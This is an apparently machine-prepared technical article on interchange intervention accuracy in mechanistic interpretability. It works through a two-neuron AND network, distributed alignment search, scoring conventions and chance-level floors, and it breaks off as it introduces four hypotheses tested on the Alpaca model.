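# Interchange Intervention Accuracy: Chance Levels, Bounds and Scores Above Task Accuracy

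## Replacing part of a network's state to test a hypothesis about it

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score for the claim that a neural network implements a given algorithm. To test the claim, a researcher replaces part of the network's internal state with the state produced by a different input and checks whether the output is the one the algorithm predicts. IIA is the share of these replacements for which the prediction is correct. It is the usual score for such claims in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run.

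Interchange intervention accuracy is easy to misread because it looks like an exam mark. Depending on the details of the experiment, the score expected from guessing varies, and the score can exceed the network's accuracy on the ordinary task.

### Why correct answers are not enough

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x + y + z, and never makes a mistake. It might add x and y first and then z, or it might add y and z first and then x. Both procedures give the same total for every input, so we cannot tell which one the network uses from its inputs and outputs alone, however many we check.

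The same problem arises with language models. A model could work out that six months after August is February in at least two ways. It could count around a circle of twelve months, or it could add 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14 and then convert 14 into February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, computes 14 first, although the circle was a reasonable guess because language models do represent the months in a circular arrangement. When they moved the relevant part of the model's state from a months question into an ordinary addition problem, the model never output a month, and it output the predicted sum in over 60% of trials (counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, an error they could only partly explain).

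Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how closely one looks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, that mostly use a "Pizza" algorithm, although earlier work had found a "Clock" algorithm in networks of similar structure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. These findings can both be right, so a researcher has to write the hypothesis down exactly before testing it.

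Networks with equal accuracy also differ in where they keep the information they use. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 small networks that track whether a sequence holds an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The size of the smallest set also varied across ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, a single attention head (a component that moves information between words) carried the answer in two runs. Other runs needed two or three heads, and in one the smallest set that the search found had five.

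Instead of replacing part of a network's state, researchers can train probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from the state. But a network can hold information without using it, so a probe's success doesn't show that the information affects the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. To learn what the network uses, researchers have to change part of the state and see whether the output changes.

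### The interchange intervention

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from earlier ones. The internal state is all of these intermediate numbers for a given input. In a language model, the text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and alter all of these numbers with perfect precision, which they cannot do with brains, economies or the weather.

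An interchange intervention runs a network on a base input but replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on a source input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the base is "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and the source is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the source, saves its internal state, and chooses a site for the replacement, such as a layer and token position or certain neurons within a layer. The researcher then runs the model on the base and overwrites the values at the site with the saved ones. Later layers recompute everything that depends on the site, and everything else keeps its base value.

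If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the numbers at that site were enough to produce the source's answer in that sentence. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else.

Replacing the state at a site is more selective than ablation, which sets the numbers there to zero and so disturbs everything the site carried, including that the sentence is English, that it states a fact, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. With replacement, the choice of source determines which of these properties the experiment changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of an Italian source, "Il Colosseo è dentro", which differs from the base in language but not in landmark. Using "The Louvre is in" as the source changes the landmark and keeps the language fixed.

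Many researchers call this procedure activation patching. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), notes that this name is slightly broader, since it also covers zeroing a site or adding noise to it. An interchange intervention always uses values that the network itself produced on another input.

### What the algorithm predicts

Moving "Paris" into a sentence about Rome locates information but does not test an algorithm. To do that, the researcher must also intervene on a high-level model, which is a small, fully explicit algorithm with named intermediate variables. For the network that adds three numbers, one high-level model computes its only intermediate variable, S = x + y, and then outputs S + z.

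The researcher also has to say where in the network S is supposed to be. This claimed match between a variable and a site is called an alignment. Strictly, an alignment also includes a rule for translating the numbers at the site into values of the variable, but the researcher doesn't have to write that rule by hand for interchange interventions. If S equals 9 on the input (4, 5, 6), then the numbers at the site when the network processes (4, 5, 6) stand for 9. This method fails if two inputs produce identical numbers at the site but different values of S, in which case the alignment was wrong.

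The researcher then makes the same replacement in both the high-level model and the network. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the high-level model, S takes its source value, 9, and z keeps its base value, 3, so the output is 12. This is the counterfactual label, defined as the high-level model's output on the base input when one variable takes its value from the source input. It differs from the correct sums of the two inputs, which are 6 and 15. If the network also outputs 12 after the replacement at the corresponding site, the result supports the hypothesis.

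A match on one pair of inputs may be weak evidence. If the site held y + z, as the rival procedure proposes, the replacement would give 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses, because the rival now predicts 15 while the original still predicts 12. Researchers run many pairs because a single pair can fail to distinguish between hypotheses.

Mueller and colleagues apply the same idea to addition with carrying. The base input is 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and the source input is 30 + 47, where 0 + 7 does not. Setting the carry variable to its source value changes the tens digit of the base sum from 4 to 3 and leaves the ones digit at 2, so the counterfactual label is 32. A network that had memorised its sums would have no carry to replace, so we would not expect it to output 32.

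A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network when the two agree on every possible interchange, meaning that, under the alignment, interventions on one have the same effects as interventions on the other. More than one algorithm can meet this standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and tested two candidate algorithms against it. Both aligned perfectly, each at several sites. Agreement under intervention is still far stronger evidence for an algorithm than agreement on ordinary answers.

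### A network small enough to work by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with only two neurons. The task is logical AND: the inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and the answer is True only when both are 1. The high-level model copies p into a variable V1 and q into a variable V2, then outputs V1 AND V2. The network computes

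H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q

H2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

and outputs True if H1 + H2 − 1 is above 0, and False otherwise. The alignment matches V1 with H1 and V2 with H2, which looks sensible, since H1 depends mostly on p and H2 mostly on q.

| Input (p, q) | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1 | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | False | False |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False | False |
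| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True | True |

The network answers all four inputs correctly. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing H1 changes its value from 0.05 to 0.45, while H2 keeps its base value of 0.50. The sum is 0.95, which is below 1, so the network outputs False. In the high-level model, V1 takes the value 1 from the source and V2 keeps the value 1 from the base, so the counterfactual label is True and the network's output does not match it.

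On the input (1, 1), the two main terms contribute 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, which does not clear the threshold. The network clears it only because each neuron also receives 0.05 from the other neuron's input. The interchange combines an H1 computed when q was 0 with an H2 computed when p was 0, so both 0.05 contributions are missing.

The network's behaviour in the state (0.45, 0.50) matters even though, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, no ordinary input produces that state. The hypothesis says that H1 plays the part of p, H2 plays the part of q, and the network combines them by AND. If that were so, changing H1 without changing H2 would still give the AND of the two values, but in this network it does not.

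However, the alignment succeeds with (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source. Replacing H1 lowers the sum to 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.60, so the network switches from True to False, as the algorithm predicts. H1 carries p well enough for some interchanges but not for others, and a graded score has to reflect this partial success.

### Whole states and directions

Replacing both H1 and H2 would make the network give its ordinary answer to the source, whatever the base, because the output depends on the input only through these two numbers. This is called whole-state patching, in which the researcher replaces the entire state at a site without first learning anything from data. Mueller and colleagues use it as a baseline under the name "Full Vector". In a language model the result is less certain, because a site usually covers one layer at one token position and the other positions still carry information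 about the base.

Whole-state patching cannot separate two variables that share a site. In the months task, Feucht and colleagues found that the starting month and the number of months to add both reach the last token position by the middle layers. Suppose the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October". Replacing the whole vector would bring over both "six" and "October", so we would expect the model to give the source's answer, April. To test for a variable that holds only the starting month, the researcher must bring over "October" and leave "two" in place, which makes the counterfactual label December.

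This calls for replacing some directions of the state and keeping the rest. Think of the vector as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A direction in that space is usually a weighted mixture of many neurons. The researcher picks k directions at right angles to one another and writes them, each with length 1, as the columns of a matrix R. Multiplying a state h by the transpose of R reads off its k coordinates along those directions, and the new state is

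h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base).

The k chosen coordinates now have their source values, and the part of the state orthogonal to them keeps its base value. If k equals the full number of dimensions, h_new equals h_source, and the procedure is the same as whole-state patching.

The result of an intervention can depend on which directions of the state are replaced. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes another AND network, whose two neurons hold p and q after a rotation by 20 degrees. Rounded, H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network outputs True when their sum exceeds 1.8. It too answers all four inputs correctly. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the neuron H1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is False, although the label is True.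 Rotating the state back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that are exactly p and q. Replacing the first of these and rotating forward again produces the state that the network has on (1, 1), so the output is True. The network does implement the algorithm, but it stores p and q along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

In a model with thousands of neurons per layer, nobody can guess the right rotation, so the same paper introduces distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher chooses a site and a number of directions, and starts from a random rotation. For each pair of base and source inputs, the high-level model supplies the counterfactual label. DAS rotates both states, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, rotates back and lets the network finish its computation. It then computes the cross-entropy loss, which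 is higher when the network gives the counterfactual label less probability. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to lower this loss over many pairs, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. DAS therefore searches for directions whose replacement makes the network output the counterfactual labels. Researchers later score the result against the same kind of labels, so *MIB* supplies one set of inputs for the search and separate sets for the scoring.

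## The definition of the metric and the choices it leaves open

For a single variable of the high-level model, Geiger and colleagues defined interchange intervention accuracy in 2022 as

IIA = (1 / |I|²) × Σ 1[ IntInv(H, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V))) ]

where the sum runs over every base input b and every source input s in the set of inputs, I.

|I| is the number of inputs, and |I|² is the number of ordered pairs of a base and a source. H is the high-level model and N is the network. V is the variable under test, and Π(V) is the site that the alignment matches with it. IntInv(H, b, s, V) is the counterfactual label, the output of H on b when V is set to the value it has on s. IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) is the network's output on b when the site is set to the values it has on s. The network outputs scores or probabilities, which κ (kappa) converts into an answer, usually by picking the most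 probable one. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the two sides match and 0 if they don't. The metric is therefore the fraction of all ordered pairs for which the two models give the same answer after the corresponding replacement is made in each.

This formula does not use the correct answer to any input. In the addition example, where the label was 12, outputs of 6 and 15 would both count as failures, although each is the correct sum for one of the inputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score depends on the high-level model only through its output under the intervention, not on its other variables, mechanisms or causal graph. Two high-level models that supply the same labels therefore get the same score, even if they are built differently.

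In 2023, in the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues extended the formula to k variables, each with its own source input:

IIA = (1 / |I|ᵏ⁺¹) × Σ 1[ τ(DII(N, R, {sⱼ}, {Yⱼ})(b)) = II(H, {τ(sⱼ)}, {Vⱼ})(τ(b)) ]

Here s₁ to sₖ are the sources, and R is the rotation that DAS learned. Yⱼ is the group of rotated directions matched with the variable Vⱼ, and Y₀ is the remaining group, which keeps its base values. DII is the network with the matched directions replaced, and II is the high-level model with the corresponding variables replaced. The function τ translates the network's inputs and outputs into those of the high-level model, for example 1 into True. The exponent is k + 1 because each test uses one base and k sources.

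### Scoring the AND network

The two-neuron AND network outputs True when H1 + H2 is above 1. Its four possible inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, few enough to score them all. The table shows H1 + H2 after H1 takes its value from the source and H2 keeps its value from the base.

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
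| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 (miss) | 1.00 (miss) |
| (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| (1, 1) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 (miss) | 1.05 |

The label is True in the four cells where the source has p = 1 and the base has q = 1. The network outputs True in only one of them. In two of the three misses, the sum is exactly 1.00, and the output is False because the rule requires a sum above 1. Geiger and colleagues' error count implies that these ties count as False. If they counted as True, the score would be 93.75%.

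Replacing H2 instead produces the same sixteen sums with base and source exchanged, and so three more misses. The network matches the label in 26 of 32 interventions, which is an IIA of 81.25%, although its task accuracy is 100%. (A network that always output False would already score 75%.)

Geiger and colleagues then adjusted the weights with a single training step on one failed interchange. Among other changes, the weight of p in H1 rose from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight of q in H2 from 0.50 to about 0.55. After the step, the network passed all 32 interventions, and its answers to the four ordinary inputs did not change.

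### How it differs from other scores

Task accuracy is a special case of IIA in which the base and the source are always the same input, as Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*. The replacement then changes nothing, so the score is the share of inputs that the network answers as the high-level model does. When the base and the source differ, IIA can be higher or lower than task accuracy. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit indicates which of the other three to report. On test grids with digits in positions that the training data had excluded, its task accuracy was 0% and its IIA was 20.60%.

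Probe accuracy can also be perfect when IIA is not. In the AND network, H1 is at most 0.05 when p = 0 and at least 0.45 when p = 1, so a probe with a cutoff at 0.25 would always recover p from H1. The same cutoff would recover q from H2. Scoring a probe only involves comparing its output with the variable's value, so it doesn't reveal the six failures, which appear only when the network is run with altered activations.

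Many papers on language models report a change in log odds instead. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and the difference between two logits is the log odds of one answer against the other. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a common normalised version. It divides the change in logit difference caused by the replacement by the gap in logit difference between the source run and the base run. A result of 0 means the replacement recovered none of the source's behaviour, and 1 means it recovered all of it. Asiaee measured this for groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972.

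Such a figure cannot be converted into an IIA. Suppose H1 + H2 − 1 is the log odds of True in the AND network. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing H1 raises the log odds from −0.45 to 0, compared with 0.05 in the source run. The replacement recovers 90% of the gap (0.45 of 0.50), but the output is still False, so the pair adds nothing to IIA. The reverse can happen too, because a small shift in log odds changes many answers if the network was close to undecided.

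### Choices that change the score

Two papers can both report "IIA" but measure different quantities. The next table applies several scoring rules to the AND network with its original weights. In a changed pair, the counterfactual label differs from the base input's label, so the network must change its output to be counted correct.

| Scoring rule | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, each variable in turn | 26 of 32 | 81.25% |
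| The same, but no input paired with itself | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| Changed and unchanged pairs weighted equally | 4 of 8 and 22 of 24 | 70.8% |
| A pair counts only if both variables match | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
| Changed pairs only | 4 of 8 | 50% |

The mix of changed and unchanged pairs probably matters most. On an unchanged pair, a replacement that has no effect still gives the right output if the network answers the base correctly, so adding unchanged pairs tends to raise the score. If researchers draw bases and sources at random, the task determines the mix, and in the AND network only a quarter of the pairs are changed. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) set the mix themselves in their binary addition experiment with *PLOT*, a method for finding sites. Pairs that change the variable and pairs that leave it unchanged each count for half of the score.

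IIA also depends on how many units each test replaces. Asiaee used pruned copies of a network that recognises handwritten digits as the high-level models. One copy kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. Each test replaced a random selection of those units in both networks and compared their answers. With the same two networks and the same alignment, the IIA was 0.990 when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement and 0.689 when the chance was 50%.

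The 2022 formula includes pairs that match an input with itself. The network passes these tests whenever its ordinary answer is right, so they raise the score if task accuracy is higher than the IIA on the remaining pairs. Only one pair in |I| is of this kind, so the effect is large with four inputs and negligible with thousands. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare only distinct inputs when they map which can be interchanged. They also discard every input that the network answers wrongly, which usually raises the score.

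A thousand inputs give a million pairs, so researchers normally test a random sample, and sampling error can move the score either way. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Asiaee applies, the score from 1,000 independently drawn pairs is within 4.3 percentage points of the score over all pairs at 95% confidence, and the score from 5,000 is within 1.9. These margins assume that the researcher chose the number of pairs beforehand. A researcher who watches the running score and stops when it looks good will tend to report too high a score. An interval that allows for such monitoring is wider, at 4.6 points either side for 5,000 pairs.

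Papers also differ in what they count as the same output. Chang and colleagues require the label to be the model's most likely token out of its whole vocabulary. Other researchers compare only the candidate answers, such as A, B, C and D in a multiple-choice question. Comparing only the candidates can't lower the score, because a token that ranks first in the whole vocabulary also ranks first among the candidates. Longer answers are harder to match. In a navigation task, Geiger and colleagues counted an intervention as correct only if the network produced the entire sequence of actions that the high-level model predicted.

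When the high-level model has several variables, one option is to test each separately and average the scores. The average can hide a large gap between variables. In one of Chang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the variable for the right answer's position scored 0.43 and the one for its letter 0.76, for an average of 0.60. Li and colleagues instead count a pair as correct only if the network matches the label for every variable. Under that rule the score cannot exceed the worst variable's score, and it is lower still when the variables fail on different pairs, as they do in the AND network.

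Replacing several variables at once, each from its own source, has no fixed effect on the score. In the AND network it gives 52 matches in 64 tests, which is again 81.25%. Once both neurons have source values, the base no longer matters and the same sixteen sums recur. In the DAS paper of Geiger and colleagues, the hypothesis with more variables scored higher in one comparison and lower in another. The first comparison used hierarchical equality, a task that presents two pairs of objects, where the answer is True if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. In one network, a hypothesis with a variable for each pair reached an IIA of 1.00, while a hypothesis with a variable for the first pair only reached 0.90. The second comparison used the language model BERT on a task about whether one sentence implies another. At layer 7, a hypothesis with two variables scored 0.65 and a hypothesis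 with one of them scored 0.88. The hypotheses in each comparison also have different labels, so the number of variables may not explain the whole difference.

A paper may report the average over sites and random seeds or only the best result. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three seeds, measured on the data they used to train the rotation. Chang and colleagues choose the site on one set of pairs, measure IIA on another, and average over several seeds. Choosing the best of many results raises the reported score when the same data are used for choosing and scoring. An ordinary confidence interval around the best result is then too optimistic, as Asiaee warns.

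### Perfect and imperfect scores

If the IIA for a variable is 100% over every pair of inputs, then the high-level model with that one intermediate variable is a causal abstraction of the network under the alignment. Geiger and colleagues state that this follows from the definition, because the formula then covers every equation that the abstraction requires. A high-level model with two intermediate variables needs more tests, because a network might respond correctly to each replacement alone but fail when both are made together. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand for hierarchical equality with three possible shapes. The task has 81 possible inputs, so a complete check takes 6,561 interventions for each variable alone and another 531,441 for the two together.

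Even a complete check covers only the states that inputs can produce at the site. Constructive abstraction, as the DAS paper defines it, requires agreement under every intervention on the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proves that agreement under interchange interventions amounts to constructive abstraction restricted to certain states that inputs produce. In the AND network, no interchange sets H1 to 0.25, so IIA does not measure what the network would do at that value.

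A reported 100% nearly always comes from a sample of input pairs. Chang and colleagues caution that a high IIA supports the hypothesis on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction. If 1,000 random pairs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. A task with a million inputs has a trillion ordered pairs, so about three billion of them could fail.

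A perfect score also leaves open what form the information takes. In the sentence task, Geiger and colleagues found directions in BERT's layer 9 with an IIA of 100% for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". They then searched within those directions for the identity of the word and reached 98%. They concluded that BERT was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. Since the two words determine the relation, moving both has the same effect on the output as moving the relation would.

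*Causal Abstraction* covers scores below 100% with a graded notion called approximate causal abstraction. The researcher chooses a way to compare the two models after an intervention, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the comparisons into one number. To get IIA, the researcher compares only the outputs, scores each comparison 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not, and takes the average. For the AND network, 81.25% means that the high-level model predicts the output correctly with probability 0.8125 when we draw one of the 32 interventions at random. A different distribution would give a different probability, as it did for Asiaee's pruned network, and a different statistic would also change the result. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of the average, so six failures would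 give the same result as thirty-two.

An average also hides where the failures are, which is why Li and colleagues consider intermediate scores hard to interpret. They trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half of the time, and found a site that scored about 0.78 for the final answer. The site appeared to carry only C, which is enough whenever "A and B" is false, because the final answer is then C.

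We can calculate the expected score for such a site if A, B and C are independent. Half of the time, C is true in the source, and both the label and the network's output are True. In the other half, the label depends on "A and B" in the source, while the network uses "A and B" from the base. The two values agree 62.5% of the time. The expected score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%, which is close to what Li and colleagues measured. A site can reach this level by reliably carrying only part of the answer.

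Li and colleagues found a similar split in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt listed ten events, such as John filling a cup with beer, followed by a question about one of them. They tested the hypothesis that the model looks up the answer by the event's position in the list. Only 24% of prompt pairs passed when the researchers made the replacement in both directions. Most failures were in the middle of the list, and the IIA was 90% for events in the first three places or the last.

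## Why the chance level depends on the labels and on the hypothesis

The two-neuron AND network has an IIA of 81.25%, and a network that always answered False would have 75%. So at most 6.25 percentage points of the score can be evidence that H1 carries p and H2 carries q.

The 75% is a floor, meaning an IIA that a procedure reaches without using any of the structure in the hypothesis. On a yes-or-no task, the best procedure of this kind can score anywhere from 50% to nearly 100%. The floor can also differ between two hypotheses about the same network, because the counterfactual labels come from the hypothesis.

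### Guessing the label

Suppose the network has K possible answers, and answer k is the counterfactual label for a share q_k of the pairs. Suppose also that a procedure ignores the pair altogether and gives answer k with frequency r_k. The guess is then independent of the label, so both are k with probability q_k × r_k. Adding this up over all K answers gives

expected IIA = Σ q_k r_k.

Uniform guessing picks each answer with frequency 1/K. Because the q's sum to 1, the expected IIA is 1/K however the labels are distributed. The right value of K is not always obvious. If any token in a language model's vocabulary counts as an answer, K is in the tens of thousands and 1/K is practically zero. But a model that follows the instruction "say yes or no" already gives only two answers before any intervention, so a chance level near zero would be far too low.

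A better strategy is to always guess the most common counterfactual label. The sum above is an average of the q's weighted by the r's, so its maximum is the largest q, reached by putting all the weight on that label. In the AND network, 12 of the 16 labels for each variable are False, so this strategy scores 75%. A replacement can reach the same score by accident. If the new state makes the network give the same answer whatever the source, the IIA is the share of pairs with that label.

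The third kind of guess uses the network's own output frequencies. The AND network outputs True on one of its four inputs, so r is 0.25 for True and 0.75 for False. The labels happen to have the same frequencies, so the expected IIA is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 62.5%. We could also take r from the network's outputs after the intervention, which is equivalent to shuffling the labels among the pairs and scoring again. Only one of those 16 outputs is True, which raises the expected IIA to 71.9%.

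A close precedent is the baseline in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a network by swapping in activations from other inputs. This baseline is the loss (a measure of error) after shuffling the correct labels against the model's outputs. It is easier to beat than a well-calibrated guess made with no information about the input, just as Σ q_k r_k is never higher than the largest q. The appendix justifies the choice on the grounds that the method aims to explain why the model makes its guesses. For testing whether a site carries a particular variable, the frequency of the most common label is the safer comparison.

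### Leaving the base alone, or copying the source

The other two floors come from running the network in ways that ignore the hypothesised variable.

If the replacement has no effect, the network gives its ordinary answer to the base. For a network that makes no mistakes, that answer matches the counterfactual label exactly when the label is the same as the base's, so the floor from the untouched base is the share of pairs whose label doesn't change. The label can stay the same even when the variable changes. For example, with (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, V1 goes from 0 to 1, but q is still 0, so the label is still False. In the AND network, the variable changes in half of the pairs, but the label changes in only a quarter.

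At the other extreme, patching the whole state can make the network give the answer it would normally give to the source input. The interchange intervention accuracy is then the share of pairs for which that answer matches the counterfactual label.

This floor depends on what else the hypothesis says should stay fixed. In some experiments nothing should stay fixed, because the counterfactual label is the source's own next token. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the score for whole-state patching then equals the network's accuracy on the source inputs. In more than 300 of that paper's comparisons, whole-state patching and a trained DAS intervention both got every test pair right, so accuracy could not distinguish between them.

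The floor is lower when the label combines information from both inputs. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for methods that try to separate the facts a language model holds about one thing, such as a city's country, continent and language. If the base city is Paris, the source city is Tokyo and the variable is the country, the label for a question about the country becomes Japan, but the label for a question about the language is still French. Patching in the whole state for Tokyo would match the first label but not the second. This probably explains a result of Mueller and colleagues, who tested the country variable in Gemma-2-2B. Whole-state patching had an IIA of around 50% or below at both token positions they tried, while DAS scored well in the middle layers.

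### The floors of the AND network

The next table gives the number of matches for each procedure when the variable under test is V1. The numbers for V2 are the same. For the two procedures that guess at random, the numbers are expected values.

| Procedure | Changed pairs (4) | Unchanged pairs (12) | All pairs (16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 2 | 6 | 8 | 50% |
| Guessing True a quarter of the time | 2 | 8 | 10 | 62.5% |
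| Always False | 2 | 10 | 12 | 75% |
| Untouched base | 0 | 12 | 12 | 75% |
| Source's own answer | 3 | 9 | 12 | 75% |
| Replacing H1 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 81.25% |

Three different procedures reach 75%, so 81.25% is a quarter of the way from the highest floor to a perfect score.

Dividing the pairs into changed and unchanged makes the result look even weaker. Replacing H1 gets only two of the four changed pairs right, both where the output should go from True to False, and none where it should go from False to True.

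The network outputs True on only one of the 16 pairs, the one with (1, 1) as both base and source. There, the intervention replaces H1 with its own value, so the network gives its ordinary answer. Its entire margin over a constant False therefore comes from a test in which the intervention changes nothing. If we leave out the pairs that match an input with itself, the network and a constant False both score 75%.

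H1 still has a connection with p, since lowering H1 switches the network from True to False when the base is (1, 1). The IIA depends only on the outputs after the replacement, so this switch gets the same score as a constant False.

### Formulas for two Boolean variables

The three-way tie at 75% is a coincidence of the AND network's evenly distributed inputs. To see this, suppose the high-level model computes V AND W, where V is true with probability p and W with probability w. (Here p is a probability, not an input as before.) We assume that V and W are independent, that the base and source are drawn independently, and that the network answers every ordinary input correctly. We replace V with its value from the source and keep W from the base.

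The label is True when V is true in the source and W is true in the base, which has probability pw. Always answering False therefore scores 1 − pw. (If pw is above one half, always answering True does better and scores pw.)

The label changes only if W is true in the base and V differs between base and source. If W is false in the base, the answer is False whatever V is. W is true in the base with probability w, and V differs with probability 2p(1 − p), because either input can be the one in which V is true. So the untouched base scores 1 − 2wp(1 − p).

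The source's own answer is wrong when V is true in the source and W differs between the two inputs, so it scores 1 − 2pw(1 − w).

Now suppose the high-level model checks whether V and W are equal. Changing V always changes the answer, whatever W is, so the untouched base scores 1 − 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5 and 82% when p is 0.9, and it is never below 50%. The source's answer scores 1 − 2w(1 − w).

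| Hypothesis | p | w | Commonest label | Untouched base | Source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V AND W | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| V AND W | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | 91% | 55% |
| V AND W | 0.5 | 0.9 | 55% | 55% | 91% |
| V AND W | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| V equals W | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| V equals W | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| V equals W | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 82% |
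| V equals W | 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Balancing the labels is not enough to bring the floor down to 50%. In the row for the equality hypothesis with p = 0.9 and w = 0.5, half the labels are True and half are False, but doing nothing scores 82% because V has the same value in most bases and sources.

In both AND rows with a 91% floor, 45% of the labels are True. In one row, a high score could come from a replacement that does nothing, and in the other from a replacement that carries over too much. Testing W instead of V swaps the two cases, so different variables need different comparisons even within one high-level model on one set of inputs.

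Equality hypotheses are common in this literature. In the hierarchical equality task of Geiger and colleagues, for instance, one variable records whether the first two objects, w and x, are equal. If a researcher drew each object independently from ten equally likely ones, w and x would be equal only 10% of the time, and the floor for the variable "w = x" would be 82%, as in the last row of the table. With a hundred objects, the floor would be about 98%. To get a floor of 50%, the researcher has to sample equal and unequal pairs equally often.

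### When the network makes mistakes

Mistakes on ordinary inputs usually lower the score of the untouched base. Suppose the network is right on a share a of the bases, for changed and unchanged pairs alike, and that a share c of the pairs is changed. On an unchanged pair, the untouched base matches the label when the network is right. On a changed pair, the correct answer to the base is the wrong answer to the test. If there are only two answers, though, the network's mistakes on changed pairs are all matches. The score is

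(1 − c)a + c(1 − a).

With 75% unchanged pairs and 85% accuracy, the floor from the untouched base is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.675, or 67.5%, compared with 75% for a perfect network. Unchanged pairs that the network answers correctly contribute 63.75 percentage points, and errors on changed pairs that happen to match the counterfactual label contribute the other 3.75. If there are more than two possible answers, only some of these errors will match, and the floor lies between 63.75% and 67.5%.

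When exactly half of the pairs are changed, the formula gives 50% for any value of a. This is a good reason to choose an even mix in a two-answer task, since the floor then doesn't depend on the network's accuracy.

Real networks rarely make mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of pair, because whatever makes a base difficult may also affect whether its label changes. Measuring this floor is therefore safer than calculating it. The researcher only has to run the network on the bases without intervening and compare its answers with the counterfactual labels. Running the network on the sources and comparing its answers with those same labels gives the other floor.

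### Four hypotheses about one language model

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests rival hypotheses that have different chance levels. The study used Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt told the model to "say yes only if it costs between" two dollar amounts and otherwise to say no, then gave a price. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99. The bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower and wider brackets. Within these limits, it answered correctly 85% of the time.

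Wu and colleagues wrote down four high-level models of the task:

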